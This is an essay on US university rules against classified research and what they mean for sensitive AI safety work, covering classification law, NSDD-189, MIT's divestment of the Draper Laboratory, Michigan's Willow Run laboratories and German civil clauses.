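# University Bans on Classified Research and Sensitive AI Safety Work

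## Classified, restricted and open research

Many American universities refuse research that has to stay secret. Some of their rules date from the Vietnam War, when students and professors objected to university laboratories doing classified work for the military. The wording varies by campus, but the rules typically bar a project if its results must stay secret or if the sponsor can block publication or decide who takes part.

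AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them from causing or assisting serious harm. Researchers publish most of it openly. In its research budget priorities, the White House (2025) put several of the field's main subjects under fundamental research, including the controllability of AI systems and their interpretability (whether people can work out what goes on inside them).

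A smaller part of the field involves secrets. A team that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon may need classified information. A company may lend outsiders an unreleased model on condition that they keep quiet about it. In June 2026 the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Whether a university that refuses secrets can host such work depends a good deal on the kind of secret, because government classification, a contract clause and a researcher's own caution put quite different demands on a campus.

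### What classification is, and what it requires

Classification is a formal act of government. The Congressional Research Service traces most of the current policy to Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 (*Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*). Under the order, information can be classified by the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials whom the president designates. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, they may do so when they judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. There are three levels, which also appear in the 1982 order reprinted in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Top Secret is for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage", Secret for serious damage, and Confidential for lesser damage.

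The second condition, which matters more for universities, is that the government must own, produce or control the information. Neither a professor nor a company can classify a paper. An agency ordinarily cannot classify what a professor found with the university's own money either, because the government does not control it. Agencies gain that control through contracts or by supplying classified material, because a researcher who builds on a classified document has to treat the result as classified too.

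If an agency classifies a project, everyone who sees the secret part needs a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified information, and a work-related reason to see that particular item. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and this can take months. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. That rule alone would exclude a large share of the graduate students in many computer science departments.

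The university itself needs permission, called a facility clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and its senior officers generally need clearances too. Classified papers and computers must stay in government-approved spaces. The most closely guarded material, much of it from intelligence sources, must stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a secure room with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and no personal phones. Before any paper, thesis or talk that draws on the work is released, the government reviews it and can refuse to approve it.

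*In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a report by a committee of MIT faculty, describes the Radiation Laboratory, where MIT did classified research on radar during the Second World War. MIT planned the laboratory for 50 people, but it had nearly 4,000 by the end of the war. The FBI investigated staff before they received clearances, and they then had to sign secrecy agreements. Classified research can still reach the open literature, but the government decides when. After the war, the laboratory's staff wrote up what they had learned in 28 published volumes, which became standard textbooks.

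The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, includes plans to speed up clearances for people and facilities and to reduce the over-classification that keeps experts out of national security work. Faster clearances would not help a doctoral student whose thesis is classified and cannot be openly published.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear information, called Restricted Data, as secret from the moment it exists, regardless of who produced or funded it. No official has to classify it, so people often call it "born secret". Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, except for information the government has since released.

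Courts have not settled how far the rule applies to private citizens. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had worked from interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case months later, after other publications printed similar material, and the higher courts never decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

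An AI safety researcher who gets a model to produce real details of nuclear weapon design might create Restricted Data in an ordinary office, with no classified contract and no clearance. A university's openness rule, which bars secret results, sponsor control of publication and the exclusion of participants, gives no protection because the secrecy would come from a statute, not from an agreement the university could have declined. Biology and hacking have no equivalent rule. A dangerous finding about a virus or a software flaw is classified only if the government owns or controls the information and an official decides to classify it.

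### Restrictions short of classification

Most of the restrictions that universities argue over are milder than classification, and people easily confuse them with it.

Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not classified but still requires set safeguards. Examples include health records, export-controlled technical data and details of critical infrastructure. Nobody needs a security clearance to see it. President Obama created the category in 2010 to replace the various labels that agencies had each invented. JASON, a group of scientists who advise US agencies, examined how the system applies outside government in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), a study requested by the National Science Foundation. The safeguards bind a private body only through a contract. If a laboratory did the same work twice, once under such a contract and once with a nonprofit's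 money, only the first project would have to follow them.

JASON also doubted that the category suits research. The rules are mostly designed for an agency giving existing information to an outsider. In research, the concern is information that nobody has yet, and JASON could not tell whether an agency may label a discovery in advance. Complying with the rules is still a burden. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, described a Pentagon rule that took effect in November 2025 and generally requires contractors that hold controlled unclassified information on their systems to implement 110 security controls. For some contracts, an outside assessor must certify the contractor every three years.

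A publication restriction is a contract term that lets a sponsor forbid, delay or approve the release of results, and it need not involve security. In autumn 1985, Menn reported in *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that federal agencies had offered Harvard contracts with such terms for studies of health policy and of economic development in cities. The National Institute of Education wanted to review statistical material before publication "for accuracy of factual data and interpretation". Harvard's practice was to negotiate these clauses out or reject the contract. A sponsor that reads a draft for a few weeks to check for a patentable invention asks for much less, because it cannot block publication.

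These terms can reach a university through a subcontract. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) describes how agencies put restrictions into contracts with industrial firms, where they may well be appropriate, and the firms pass them on to universities they hire to do open research. In one aerospace case, a small company asked the agency to remove the restrictions from the university's share of the work. The agency refused, and the contract for basic research fell through.

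An outside researcher who gets early access to an unreleased model may sign an agreement not to reveal how it works or when it will come out. This is a private agreement, so the usual remedy for a breach is a lawsuit, whereas leaking classified information can be a crime. Some of these agreements protect only what the company supplied and leave the researcher free to report her findings. Others also give the company a say over the findings, which in effect restricts publication. Chan and colleagues were already concerned in 2002 about the effect of industry sponsorship on openness at MIT.

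Accepting any such limit can restrict who works on a project as well as delay publication. Export control laws require a license before certain technology is shared with foreign nationals, even if they are students in a laboratory in the United States. Fundamental research is exempt, but as the National Research Council explained, a project can lose its exemption once the university agrees that a sponsor must review the results before anyone shares them. The university may then need a license before a foreign student can join.

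Finally, researchers may withhold information without being asked. The National Research Council counted self-governance by scientists among the main ways research is restricted, alongside classification and export control. In 1940, American physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission. A computer scientist today might report that a certain prompt gets a model to explain a cyberattack, but leave out the prompt's wording. The worry in such cases is an information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. Openness rules mostly govern universities' agreements with sponsors, so they rarely apply to these choices. Withholding information still hinders science, because other researchers cannot check it.

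### How US policy drew the line

The present line between open and secret research dates from a dispute in the 1980s. The Soviet Union was collecting Western military technology, and officials began to suspect the universities. Menn reported that in 1981 the State Department asked Harvard and several other universities to monitor visiting Chinese students, and that Harvard refused. The Defense Department asked some scientific conferences to keep non-citizens out. President Reagan's 1982 classification order loosened the test for secrecy. Officials no longer had to show "identifiable damage" to national security, only that they could reasonably expect damage.

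Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, and Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences, arranged for a panel to study the matter. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired it, and its members came from government, industry and universities. The Corson report appeared in September 1982. The panel accepted that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but concluded that open scientific communication had contributed little to this. It also thought controls could slow the passage of results into American industry and weapons and make it harder for universities to train researchers.

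The panel concluded that a very large share of university research should be fully open, that some areas plainly called for classification, and that limited restrictions short of classification were appropriate for a small "gray area" in between. Later defenders of open research tend to quote the main conclusion and leave out the gray area, though much of the argument since then has been about it.

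In 1984 the Pentagon proposed a policy for something like that middle category. It would review unclassified papers from research it funded, in fields it considered sensitive, before the authors could publish. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford said their universities would refuse research on those terms. By Menn's account, Pentagon officials dropped a plan to withhold publication rights on basic research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program, under pressure from Harvard and other universities that did not accept restricted work.

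On September 21, 1985, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It is hard to say how much the universities' refusals contributed to it. Menn, writing in a Harvard paper, gave Harvard and its allies much of the credit, while the directive's text cites the Corson report. The directive defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes research that its owners normally restrict for commercial or national security reasons, as well as industrial development and production.

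When national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the means of control is classification. An agency must decide before making an award whether the work should be classified. If so, the usual rules for classified work apply. If not, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, unless a statute provides for the restriction. Agencies must also review their awards periodically, so a project that begins in the open could in principle be classified later.

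On paper, the directive eliminated the gray area between classified and open research. This suits universities, including those that refuse classified work. The Association of American Universities still recommends, in *Security Classification*, that classification be the "primary mechanism" for restricting access to research results. A clear boundary lets a university know in advance what it is accepting or refusing, which a vague label such as "sensitive" does not. In 2002, the presidents of the National Academies warned that vague criteria leave scientists and officials unsure what the rules forbid.

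The protection has gaps. It covers only federally funded work, so it does not stop a company that pays for research from demanding a veto over the paper. It also does not override export control laws, which are statutes. A university can lose the protection by accepting a restriction, as the export rules show. NSDD-189 is a presidential directive, not an act of Congress, so any later president could withdraw it.

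Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 would remain in effect. But a few years later, university officials told the National Research Council that agencies were increasingly marking research "sensitive but unclassified" and asking for limits on that basis. One case concerned networks of small wireless sensors. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded the idea in the mid-1990s, and an active academic field developed around it. DARPA then moved to classify or otherwise restrict the technology, and academic work on its security uses withered, according to the researchers' side. The directive does permit classification, but the case shows that a field can start in the open and lose part of its academic base when the government later restricts it.

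### Where the directive stands in 2026

NSDD-189 is still in force, alongside a growing number of security checks. In 2024, JASON considered whether competition with China justified reopening the policy and judged that its principles remained valid. In August 2025, the Pentagon released guidance that, according to COGR's summary, tells officials to avoid publication reviews for fundamental research unless a law or regulation requires them. The guidance presumes that basic research and on-campus applied research are fundamental.

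In January 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, issued a memorandum called "Fundamental Research Security Initiatives and Implementation". *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, from the Defense Department (which the administration now calls the Department of War), announced a ban on fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies, a shared store of risk reviews, and work on automated vetting. According to the American Institute of Physics's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), officials must also make yearly spot checks of every award that already carries security measures and at least a quarter of the rest. The announced steps include no new limit on what researchers may publish.

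The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), released in March, puts the memorandum into practice and still takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189. Reviewers use it to check a researcher's foreign recruitment programs, funding, patents and links to banned organizations. Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026) counts thirteen lists of banned organizations, up from four. A project may not involve collaboration with anyone on these lists or use their equipment. If a researcher has published with someone at a listed institution in the past five years, the proposal needs extra precautions but is not supposed to be rejected for that reason.

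The White House said in its August strategy that American research "remains open". By October the Pentagon was threatening 30 universities with the loss of federal money unless they reexamined their foreign partnerships, and Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, reported that institutions were cutting these ties. The Pentagon targeted both papers and foreign scientists in the 1980s, and its recent measures target foreign scientists. An unclassified AI safety project on a campus can still take Pentagon money and publish all its findings if its collaborators pass vetting.

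## MIT and the Instrumentation Laboratory, 1969 to 1973

Some universities had turned away military work well before the 1985 directive separated classified from open research. In the best-known case, MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory between 1969 and 1973. The laboratory designed guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also did classified work for the military.

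### The laboratory under Draper

Charles Stark Draper, an MIT engineer, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the early 1930s to improve aircraft instruments. After the Second World War he concentrated on inertial navigation, which lets a vehicle track its own position without outside signals. Gyroscopes measure changes in direction, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate the vehicle's position from a known starting point. The method suits missiles because there is no incoming signal for an enemy to jam.

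In 1957 the Navy hired the laboratory to design the guidance system for Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch underwater. Its successor, Poseidon, first flew in 1968 and could deliver several warheads. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own anniversary history by Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, describes the laboratory's role as "design agent". This work was much closer to a finished weapon than most university research is. The laboratory designed each system, built and flight-tested prototypes, and certified the drawings from which companies manufactured the final product.

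Until 1961 nearly all the laboratory's research contracts were military. Then NASA hired it to guide the Apollo spacecraft to the moon, and about half its funding became civilian. Chan and colleagues report that Apollo was unclassified because NASA insisted on it, while the missile work stayed heavily classified. Both used much the same technology, and Apollo's inertial unit was a slightly modified version of the one in the Polaris missile.

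At the height of Apollo, the laboratory employed more than 2,000 people. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research*, from October 1969, put the laboratory's Pentagon funding at about $27 million a year, half its budget. Until the late 1960s, the laboratory had a "thesis declassification officer". Howard Johnson, MIT's president during the dispute, later recalled being surprised in his early days there to find that some student theses were classified.

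MIT received more Pentagon money than any other American university, $108 million a year according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. Only $17 million of this paid for research on campus, which was generally not secret. The Instrumentation and Lincoln laboratories accounted for almost 70% of MIT's research spending in fiscal 1969, but administrators had almost no control over which projects the laboratories took on. MIT had discussed loosening or cutting its ties to the two laboratories in 1956 and 1963 but had changed nothing.

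### The research stoppage

The protest of March 4, 1969 began as a dinner conversation among physics graduate students, who wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. Murray Eden, an electrical engineering professor who helped plan the protest, gives the history in his introduction to *March 4* (Allen, 1970), a book of the day's talks. The students settled on a more practical one-day halt. In November 1968 three of them, Joel Feigenbaum, Alan Chodos and Ira Rubenzahl, took a draft statement to Kurt Gottfried, a visiting physics professor, who rewrote it and showed it to colleagues. Forty-eight professors eventually sponsored the event, including the linguist Noam Chomsky and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

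Students and professors worked together uneasily. Many students thought the professors timid, while the professors worried about damaging MIT. The students had formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee before the end of 1968. In January the professors set up their own group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the two groups sponsored the day jointly. Some colleagues who shared the organizers' aims objected that scientists should not stop work, or that the call would divide the faculty over something unrelated to education. They suggested an official convocation instead, but the organizers turned this down, partly because it would have lost the tone of protest and partly because nobody had consulted the students.

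In their statement, the faculty members said that the misuse of scientific knowledge threatened human existence. They opposed a planned antimissile system, a larger nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons, and they asked scientists to move research from military technology to environmental and social problems. The statement contained no complaint about secrecy. According to Eden, neither the students nor the professors saw the stoppage as an action against MIT.

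The students soon turned to the Instrumentation Laboratory. They objected most to Poseidon, because they believed missiles with several warheads would speed up the arms race. They planned a march on the laboratory for April 15, but Draper met them and invited a group to lunch, and the march became an open-air discussion. On April 21 the students' committee asked Johnson to halt all research related to tactical and strategic weapons. He refused and appointed a panel to study the two laboratories.

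### The Pounds Panel

William Pounds, dean of MIT's management school, chaired the panel. Its 22 members included professors, students and laboratory staff, among them Chomsky and two engineers from the Instrumentation Laboratory, David Hoag and Philip Bowditch. The panel held 20 formal meetings, some in public, and many members went to Washington to talk with senators and officials. Draper called the investigation an "inquisition". While it was under way, MIT accepted no new classified projects but let existing military ones continue.

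The panel reported in May and again in October 1969. It assumed that MIT would keep both laboratories, and it made four recommendations:

- The laboratories and MIT should look for new projects that would give a better balance between military and civilian research.
- The laboratories should have more to do with education on campus.
- MIT should make intensive efforts to reduce classification and clearance barriers in the laboratories.
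- MIT should set up a standing committee to oversee them.

The panel also wanted the laboratories to turn down projects that involved developing a prototype weapons system, except in a "grave national emergency".

Its members all judged the Poseidon missile improper for a university laboratory because it was past basic research. They disagreed about the Instrumentation Laboratory's work on controls for aircraft that take off and land vertically. The majority defended the project because such aircraft could carry passengers between cities and were still far from a production prototype. According to Time, Chomsky replied that their main use would be "repressing domestic insurgency" in countries under American influence. The majority judged the project by how close it was to a weapon and Chomsky by who would probably use it, and these tests can give opposite answers for any technology with both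 civilian and military uses.

On October 22 the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try out the recommendations. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* described the vote as a decision to keep the laboratories, though that decision was provisional. Johnson told the same meeting that the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed. He also warned that MIT might have to cut its ties completely if it could not find the money for civilian work.

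### Why conversion failed

That autumn the executive committee of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing board, formalized the weapons rule. MIT would take on no new obligations to design or develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but it could continue to advance technology with defense applications. Johnson declared the 1969–70 academic year a trial to find out whether the laboratories could serve their sponsors under this rule.

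The rule covered the core of the Instrumentation Laboratory's military business, which was its work as a design agent, turning ideas into systems the Navy could buy. The Navy was then starting on Trident I, the missile that would follow Poseidon, and the laboratory regarded the guidance contract as key to its future. John Sheehan, a chemist and one of the sponsors of March 4, led the new standing committee, which reviewed every proposal and became known as the "Morals Committee". The Trident proposal stalled over doubts that it would meet the new standard.

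Little civilian money was available to make up for the loss. Administrators agreed that it would have to come from Washington, where the Nixon administration was cutting budgets. NASA's funding of the laboratory was also declining as Apollo wound down. The main new source was a $1 million Ford Foundation grant to help convert the two laboratories, while the Pentagon was paying $27 million a year to the Instrumentation Laboratory alone.

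Even Charles Miller, whom MIT had chosen to replace Draper as the laboratory's director, had doubts about the grant. Miller was a civil engineer who had applied computers to urban problems. In October 1969, shortly before taking over, he wrote privately to Johnson that MIT's existing center for civilian research, the Urban Systems Laboratory, was $500,000 short, and that it would be a mistake to neglect it while giving a "misleading illusion" of converting the Instrumentation Laboratory. A coalition of radical groups got hold of the memo and released it as proof that conversion was a fraud. Sternhell's *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* quoted Miller's reply that they had misread a note about short-term finances and that there was more than one way to convert a laboratory. The shortfall still showed how little money MIT had for the civilian research it wanted.

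Draper opposed the change. He told the *Crimson* that he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems and asked, "But why tear down what we've already built up?" He expected some researchers to leave for better-paid jobs if civilian funding fell short. MIT described his departure as a retirement, but Draper told *The New York Times* that he had been fired. He was back as the laboratory's president before the end of 1970.

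His resistance probably mattered less than the other two obstacles, since removing him produced neither new sponsors nor a plan that Miller believed in. The weapons rule closed off the laboratory's main line of military work, and nobody offered enough civilian work to replace it. One year was also a short trial for an organization of about 2,000 people, and the laboratory spent part of it coping with demonstrations. In early November protesters blocked the way to Johnson's office and tried to close the laboratory, until police cleared the streets.

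Johnson announced on May 20, 1970, that MIT could continue managing Lincoln Laboratory much as before. Under the Corporation's rule, however, it could not remain responsible for the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. MIT would divest the laboratory despite what Chan and colleagues call severe financial consequences for the university.

### Why MIT kept Lincoln

Lincoln Laboratory began in 1950, when the Air Force asked MIT for help with air defense. James Killian, then MIT's president, did not think the university should carry out classified research on its Cambridge campus, so MIT built the laboratory next to an airfield in Bedford, several miles away. It also moved classified work from an electronics laboratory on campus to the new site. Lincoln's early projects included a chain of radars across the far north to warn of Soviet bombers.

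By 1969 Lincoln was at least as secret as the Instrumentation Laboratory and more directly involved in the war that students were protesting. It had developed a radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters through jungle foliage. The Corporation's rule prohibited work on missile guidance for a submarine fleet but allowed the radar, because the rule permitted research with defense applications and a radar is not itself a weapon. If MIT had banned secret research instead, it would have had to give up Lincoln too, but it could have kept the Apollo work.

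Moderate students and professors at MIT did object to secrecy itself, arguing that the laboratories' classified work violated the principle of free inquiry. The Pounds Panel also wanted less classified work. Faculty at MIT's Center for International Studies decided during the 1960s that classified research in the social sciences did real harm, and phased it out. The center dismantled its last room of classified files in 1972. MIT later closed its campus to classified research in general under a separate policy.

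Money may also have helped Lincoln. According to MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972), Lincoln spent about $64 million in fiscal 1970, more than all the research on campus. Losing both laboratories would have cut MIT's research spending by roughly two thirds. Johnson's stated reason was the weapons rule, and Lincoln's work does fit it better, but the university also had a strong incentive to interpret the rule in Lincoln's favor.

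Lincoln was looking for civilian work too. In 1970–71 it increased its air traffic control group from 10 people to 28 and received Environmental Protection Agency funding to detect air pollution with lasers. These programs were a small part of its work, and the balance between civilian and military work never shifted very far. The lab's *2025 Funding by Mission Area* shows 94% of its funding coming from the Department of War.

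### The laboratory leaves MIT

In June 1970 the Draper Laboratory became a separate division of MIT with its own board. Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, chaired the board and ran the divestment. His team considered selling the laboratory to its employees, with their retirement fund as capital, or making it part of a large defense contractor, but chose to make it an independent nonprofit corporation. The laboratory owned little of value apart from its people and their ideas, and the board thought a nonprofit had the best chance of keeping them. Sponsors also relied on the laboratory for impartial advice about what to buy from industry, which would be harder to give as a for-profit company.

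The laboratory's work continued during the three years MIT took to divest it. In its first year as a division of MIT, the laboratory spent $46 million, about 8% less than the year before, and had 1,714 people, about 10% fewer. It supported Poseidon through operational tests and patrols. With Army sponsorship, it also continued work on the controls for vertical take-off aircraft that had divided the Pounds Panel.

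In 1971 the Navy gave the laboratory overall responsibility for designing Trident I's guidance system. The laboratory still belonged to MIT, which had already decided that it could take on no more new missiles. MIT presumably tolerated the work because the laboratory was being divested and needed contracts to survive. The board had named a "viable future mode of existence" as the first requirement for a successful divestment.

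The Draper Laboratory became independent on July 1, 1973. The government agreed to transfer its contracts from MIT to the new corporation. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, helped with this and later joined the laboratory's board. Employees kept their benefits and could still use MIT's libraries, medical department and athletic facilities. In 1976 the laboratory moved into a new building in Cambridge. The board had wanted the building to be as near to MIT as possible.

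Draper Laboratory's missile work grew. Trident I went to sea with Draper guidance in 1979. According to the laboratory's latest annual report, quoted in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* (Wiltshire, April 1980), its "principal endeavor" was still guidance for Air Force and Navy strategic systems. Protesters handed out leaflets at its doors every Monday. During the 1980s it worked on Trident II and on the Air Force's MX missile, which could carry up to ten warheads. In 1983 the laboratory's opponents put a measure on the Cambridge ballot that would have made the city a nuclear-free zone and threatened the laboratory's work there. Voters rejected it by 60% to 40%.

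The laboratory, now called Draper, still works on guidance for the Navy's submarine missiles. Under a Navy contract worth about $2.2 billion, it maintains the Trident II guidance system and does research toward the next one, with 80% of the work in Cambridge, according to AFCEA's *Navy Contracts Weapon Guidance Systems*. ExchangeMonitor's *Navy awards $454 million D5 contract mod to Draper Lab* (2025) reported a further award in December 2025. Draper also works on spacecraft, other national security projects and biotechnology. It has more than 2,300 employees, according to its *About Us* page, and 990finder's *Charles Stark Draper Laboratory Inc*, which compiles tax filings, lists revenue of $949 million for the year to June 2025.

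### What divestment changed

Divestment changed MIT in some ways. The Draper Laboratory had accounted for more than a quarter of the university's research spending in 1970–71. From 1973, MIT was no longer responsible for the design of nuclear missiles, and its president and faculty committees no longer had to decide which weapons projects were acceptable for the laboratory, an argument that had taken up much of 1969 and 1970.

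Daily life at MIT may not have changed much. Administrators had barely controlled the laboratory to begin with. The two institutions agreed in 1973 that graduate students could continue thesis research there, and Morgan and colleagues count 725 MIT students who completed degrees this way over the next 25 years. In 1979 a third of the laboratory's directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research there. Some of these students may have known little about its main business, since the MIT catalogue advertised "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles" while the annual report listed Trident and cruise missiles. MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly opposed the 1983 ballot measure. Professors who need classified facilities can still turn to Draper as well as Lincoln.

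The post of thesis declassification officer no longer existed by the end of the 1960s, before MIT decided to divest, so divestment did not end the laboratory's classified theses.

There is much less support for the other reading, that divestment changed the research. The laboratory designed guidance for Polaris and Poseidon under MIT and for Trident I and Trident II after divestment, and the Navy paid for all of it. Military work became a larger share of the laboratory's work in the 1970s, but the end of Apollo is enough to explain that. The big drop in staff came much later, from slightly over 2,000 in 1988 to 1,104 in 1995, as the Cold War ended and the development of Trident II finished. The government's demand for missiles affected the laboratory far more than the change of ownership did.

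Independence even made the missile work easier. Morgan and colleagues write that the laboratory could make decisions without going through MIT and could charge fees on its contracts to fund its own research. They are not neutral, since Hoag had sat on the Pounds Panel and O'Connor had helped carry out the divestment. But the Navy's contracts confirm their main point, that the laboratory was free to build what MIT's rule had forbidden.

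If MIT had kept the laboratory and enforced the rule, the Navy would have needed another designer for Trident I. It would probably have found one, perhaps by hiring away Draper's engineers, but the missile could have been late or less accurate. Many of the student activists had wanted something like this. They had asked MIT to stop the weapons work or turn it to peaceful uses, not to part with the laboratory, and MIT could no longer make either change after July 1, 1973.

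## How Michigan, Stanford and other universities gave up their secret laboratories

Michigan, Stanford, Columbia and Cornell also gave up military laboratories in the late 1960s and early 1970s. MIT had ruled out weapons work but not secrecy, so it could keep Lincoln Laboratory and its classified research. Stanford's faculty instead ruled out secret research. Michigan tried to refuse both secret research and research meant to kill, but for several years its rules blocked almost no research.

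### Willow Run Laboratories

In 1946 the federal government sold the University of Michigan a wartime bomber plant for $1, expecting the university to use it for military research. The plant stood at Willow Run airport, about fifteen miles from the center of Ann Arbor. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026) tells the history of the laboratories that the university set up there. Rohde, a historian at Michigan, wrote it as a warning about the computing center that the university plans to build with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

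Most of Willow Run's contracts were classified. Its researchers worked on the BOMARC antiaircraft missile, on missile defense, and on radar, infrared and acoustic devices for finding people and vehicles. About half the employees had doctorates, but the university did not let them join its faculty, because it wanted to separate classified work from teaching.

The BOMARC contract was worth $9 million in 1956. The largest program, Project Michigan, studied battlefield surveillance for the armed forces. Rohde puts it at $9 million in 1959 alone and $28 million by 1963. In an old article in The Michigan Daily, the student newspaper, Robert Hess, who directed the project from 1962 to 1965, put it at $70 million over 13 years. These sums are hard to reconcile, but Willow Run clearly took in far more federal research money than the professors on campus did.

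Keeping the laboratories apart from the campus caused trouble early on. In 1949 the director complained that they contributed nothing to the university's teaching. Morale was low and many employees left. In the 1950s the university asked a committee of science and engineering professors whether it should do research that its own faculty would not ordinarily choose and that had no use in teaching. The members could not "agree on any basic justification" for the weapons work. They considered cutting ties but decided the money was too good to give up.

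Instead, the committee recommended closer ties. The university set aside $250,000, about 5% of Project Michigan's contract, for professors whose basic research might be useful for combat surveillance. Mathematicians and engineers won grants, and so did psychologists and philosophers, who reworked their theories of logic to fit. Pentagon officials called this kind of adaptation "painting projects blue".

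Willow Run's work became much harder to defend during the Vietnam War. Its staff developed acoustic and seismic devices that American forces used to detect guerrillas, and some staff went to Vietnam and Thailand to help in the field. In October 1967 the student newspaper, The Michigan Daily, ran a four-part series on secret research. The university then had $21.5 million of Pentagon research, $9.7 million of it secret, according to the Daily's *'U' and Willow Run* (1973).

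### Barring secrecy and barring a purpose

The faculty appointed a group under Robert Elderfield, a chemist, to review the university's policy. In 1968 the faculty and the Regents, Michigan's governing board, adopted its rules. The Michigan Daily's *Locking the files on research* (1970) lists four things that the university would no longer accept:

- contracts "the specific purpose of which is to destroy human beings" or to incapacitate them
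- contracts that prevented it from disclosing that they existed or who the sponsor was
- contracts whose purpose and scope it could not disclose
- classified projects, unless they would contribute significantly to knowledge or improve the research capability of the investigator or the unit

The ban on research meant to kill is a rule about purpose, and the other three are about secrecy. A university can have one kind of rule without the other. An openly published study of how to make explosives deadlier would satisfy a secrecy rule but break a purpose rule. A classified test of whether an AI model can help someone build a biological weapon would break a strict secrecy rule but not a ban on research meant to kill, because the test is intended to prevent deaths.

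Secrecy is also easier to judge than purpose. A contract normally states whether the sponsor can withhold the results, but reviewers have to infer a project's purpose, and people can describe the same project in very different ways. Michigan's review committee once considered a proposal for the Army's tank command that could have improved the detection of enemy vehicles. As The Michigan Daily reported from the minutes, a member named Knox objected that the work would make weapons more effective. Others answered that the Pentagon develops weapons using knowledge from many sources, including unclassified ones.

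By March 1970 the committee had considered 119 classified proposals and approved all but one, which it found too narrowly military. Laboratory directors may have weeded out some doubtful projects beforehand. But Geoffrey Norman, the vice president for research, said he did not think the university had been doing much that was improper before, or that its policy had changed much since. *The big 'U' and the big war* (Robinson, 1972) likewise says that the university seldom enforced the restrictions.

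The committee approved nearly all of Willow Run's contracts under the 1968 standard, because it read "specific purpose" to mean actual weapons and not the sensors and radar that make weapons effective. This conflicts with Rohde's account, which says the contracts did not meet the standard and goes straight on to the separation in 1972. She may be right that many of them did not meet the standard as written.

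Rules based on a project's purpose work better when the purpose is obvious. The University of Kansas prohibits research whose intended results could destroy or incapacitate human life. In *Classified Research and the Open University*, Roberts recalls reviewing a proposal titled "The KILL Missile System" from a new professor there.

German universities have much broader purpose rules. A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits a university to research for civilian or peaceful ends. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986, and about 70 German universities had one by the early 2020s. Some clauses ban military research outright, while others only express an aim, which makes them hard to enforce against a professor who disagrees. A strict clause can exclude a project for the German army even if the researchers publish everything, but it does not exclude secret work for a car manufacturer.

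German states regulate their own universities, so the legal position of civil clauses varies by state. Bremen changed its law in 2015 to require them. North Rhine-Westphalia introduced a similar requirement in 2014 but dropped it in 2019, leaving the choice to each university. Bavaria has banned the clauses since August 2024, and its law also lets the German armed forces and NATO allies use research results for military purposes. Peace groups, a teachers' union and others challenged the ban in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025.

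Both sides of the German dispute over civil clauses can appeal to the constitution, which protects freedom of research. A professor can argue that a civil clause blocks a lawful project, and a university can argue that a state ban on such clauses interferes with its right to govern itself. This is less of a problem for an American openness rule because it lets researchers choose their own subjects.

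### Michigan lets Willow Run go

In October 1971 Michigan's faculty assembly voted to bar most classified research. The Regents and the university's president, Robben Fleming, resisted, and the two sides argued for months. One dispute was over how long sponsors could hold back results. The faculty wanted to limit every sponsor, public or private, to a year, which would have given companies time to apply for patents. The Regents insisted that the limit apply only to classified federal research.

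The policy the Regents adopted in March 1972 set the one-year limit and kept a ban on research with a "clear and foreseeable" purpose of killing or incapacitating people. Robinson points out that the government never promised to declassify results by a given date, so the time limit alone should have ruled out all classified federal contracts. But the Regents exempted Willow Run until the university could dispose of it. The Michigan Daily's *Research proposal* (1971) estimated that Willow Run held 88% of the university's classified projects, so the exemption covered most of the secret research.

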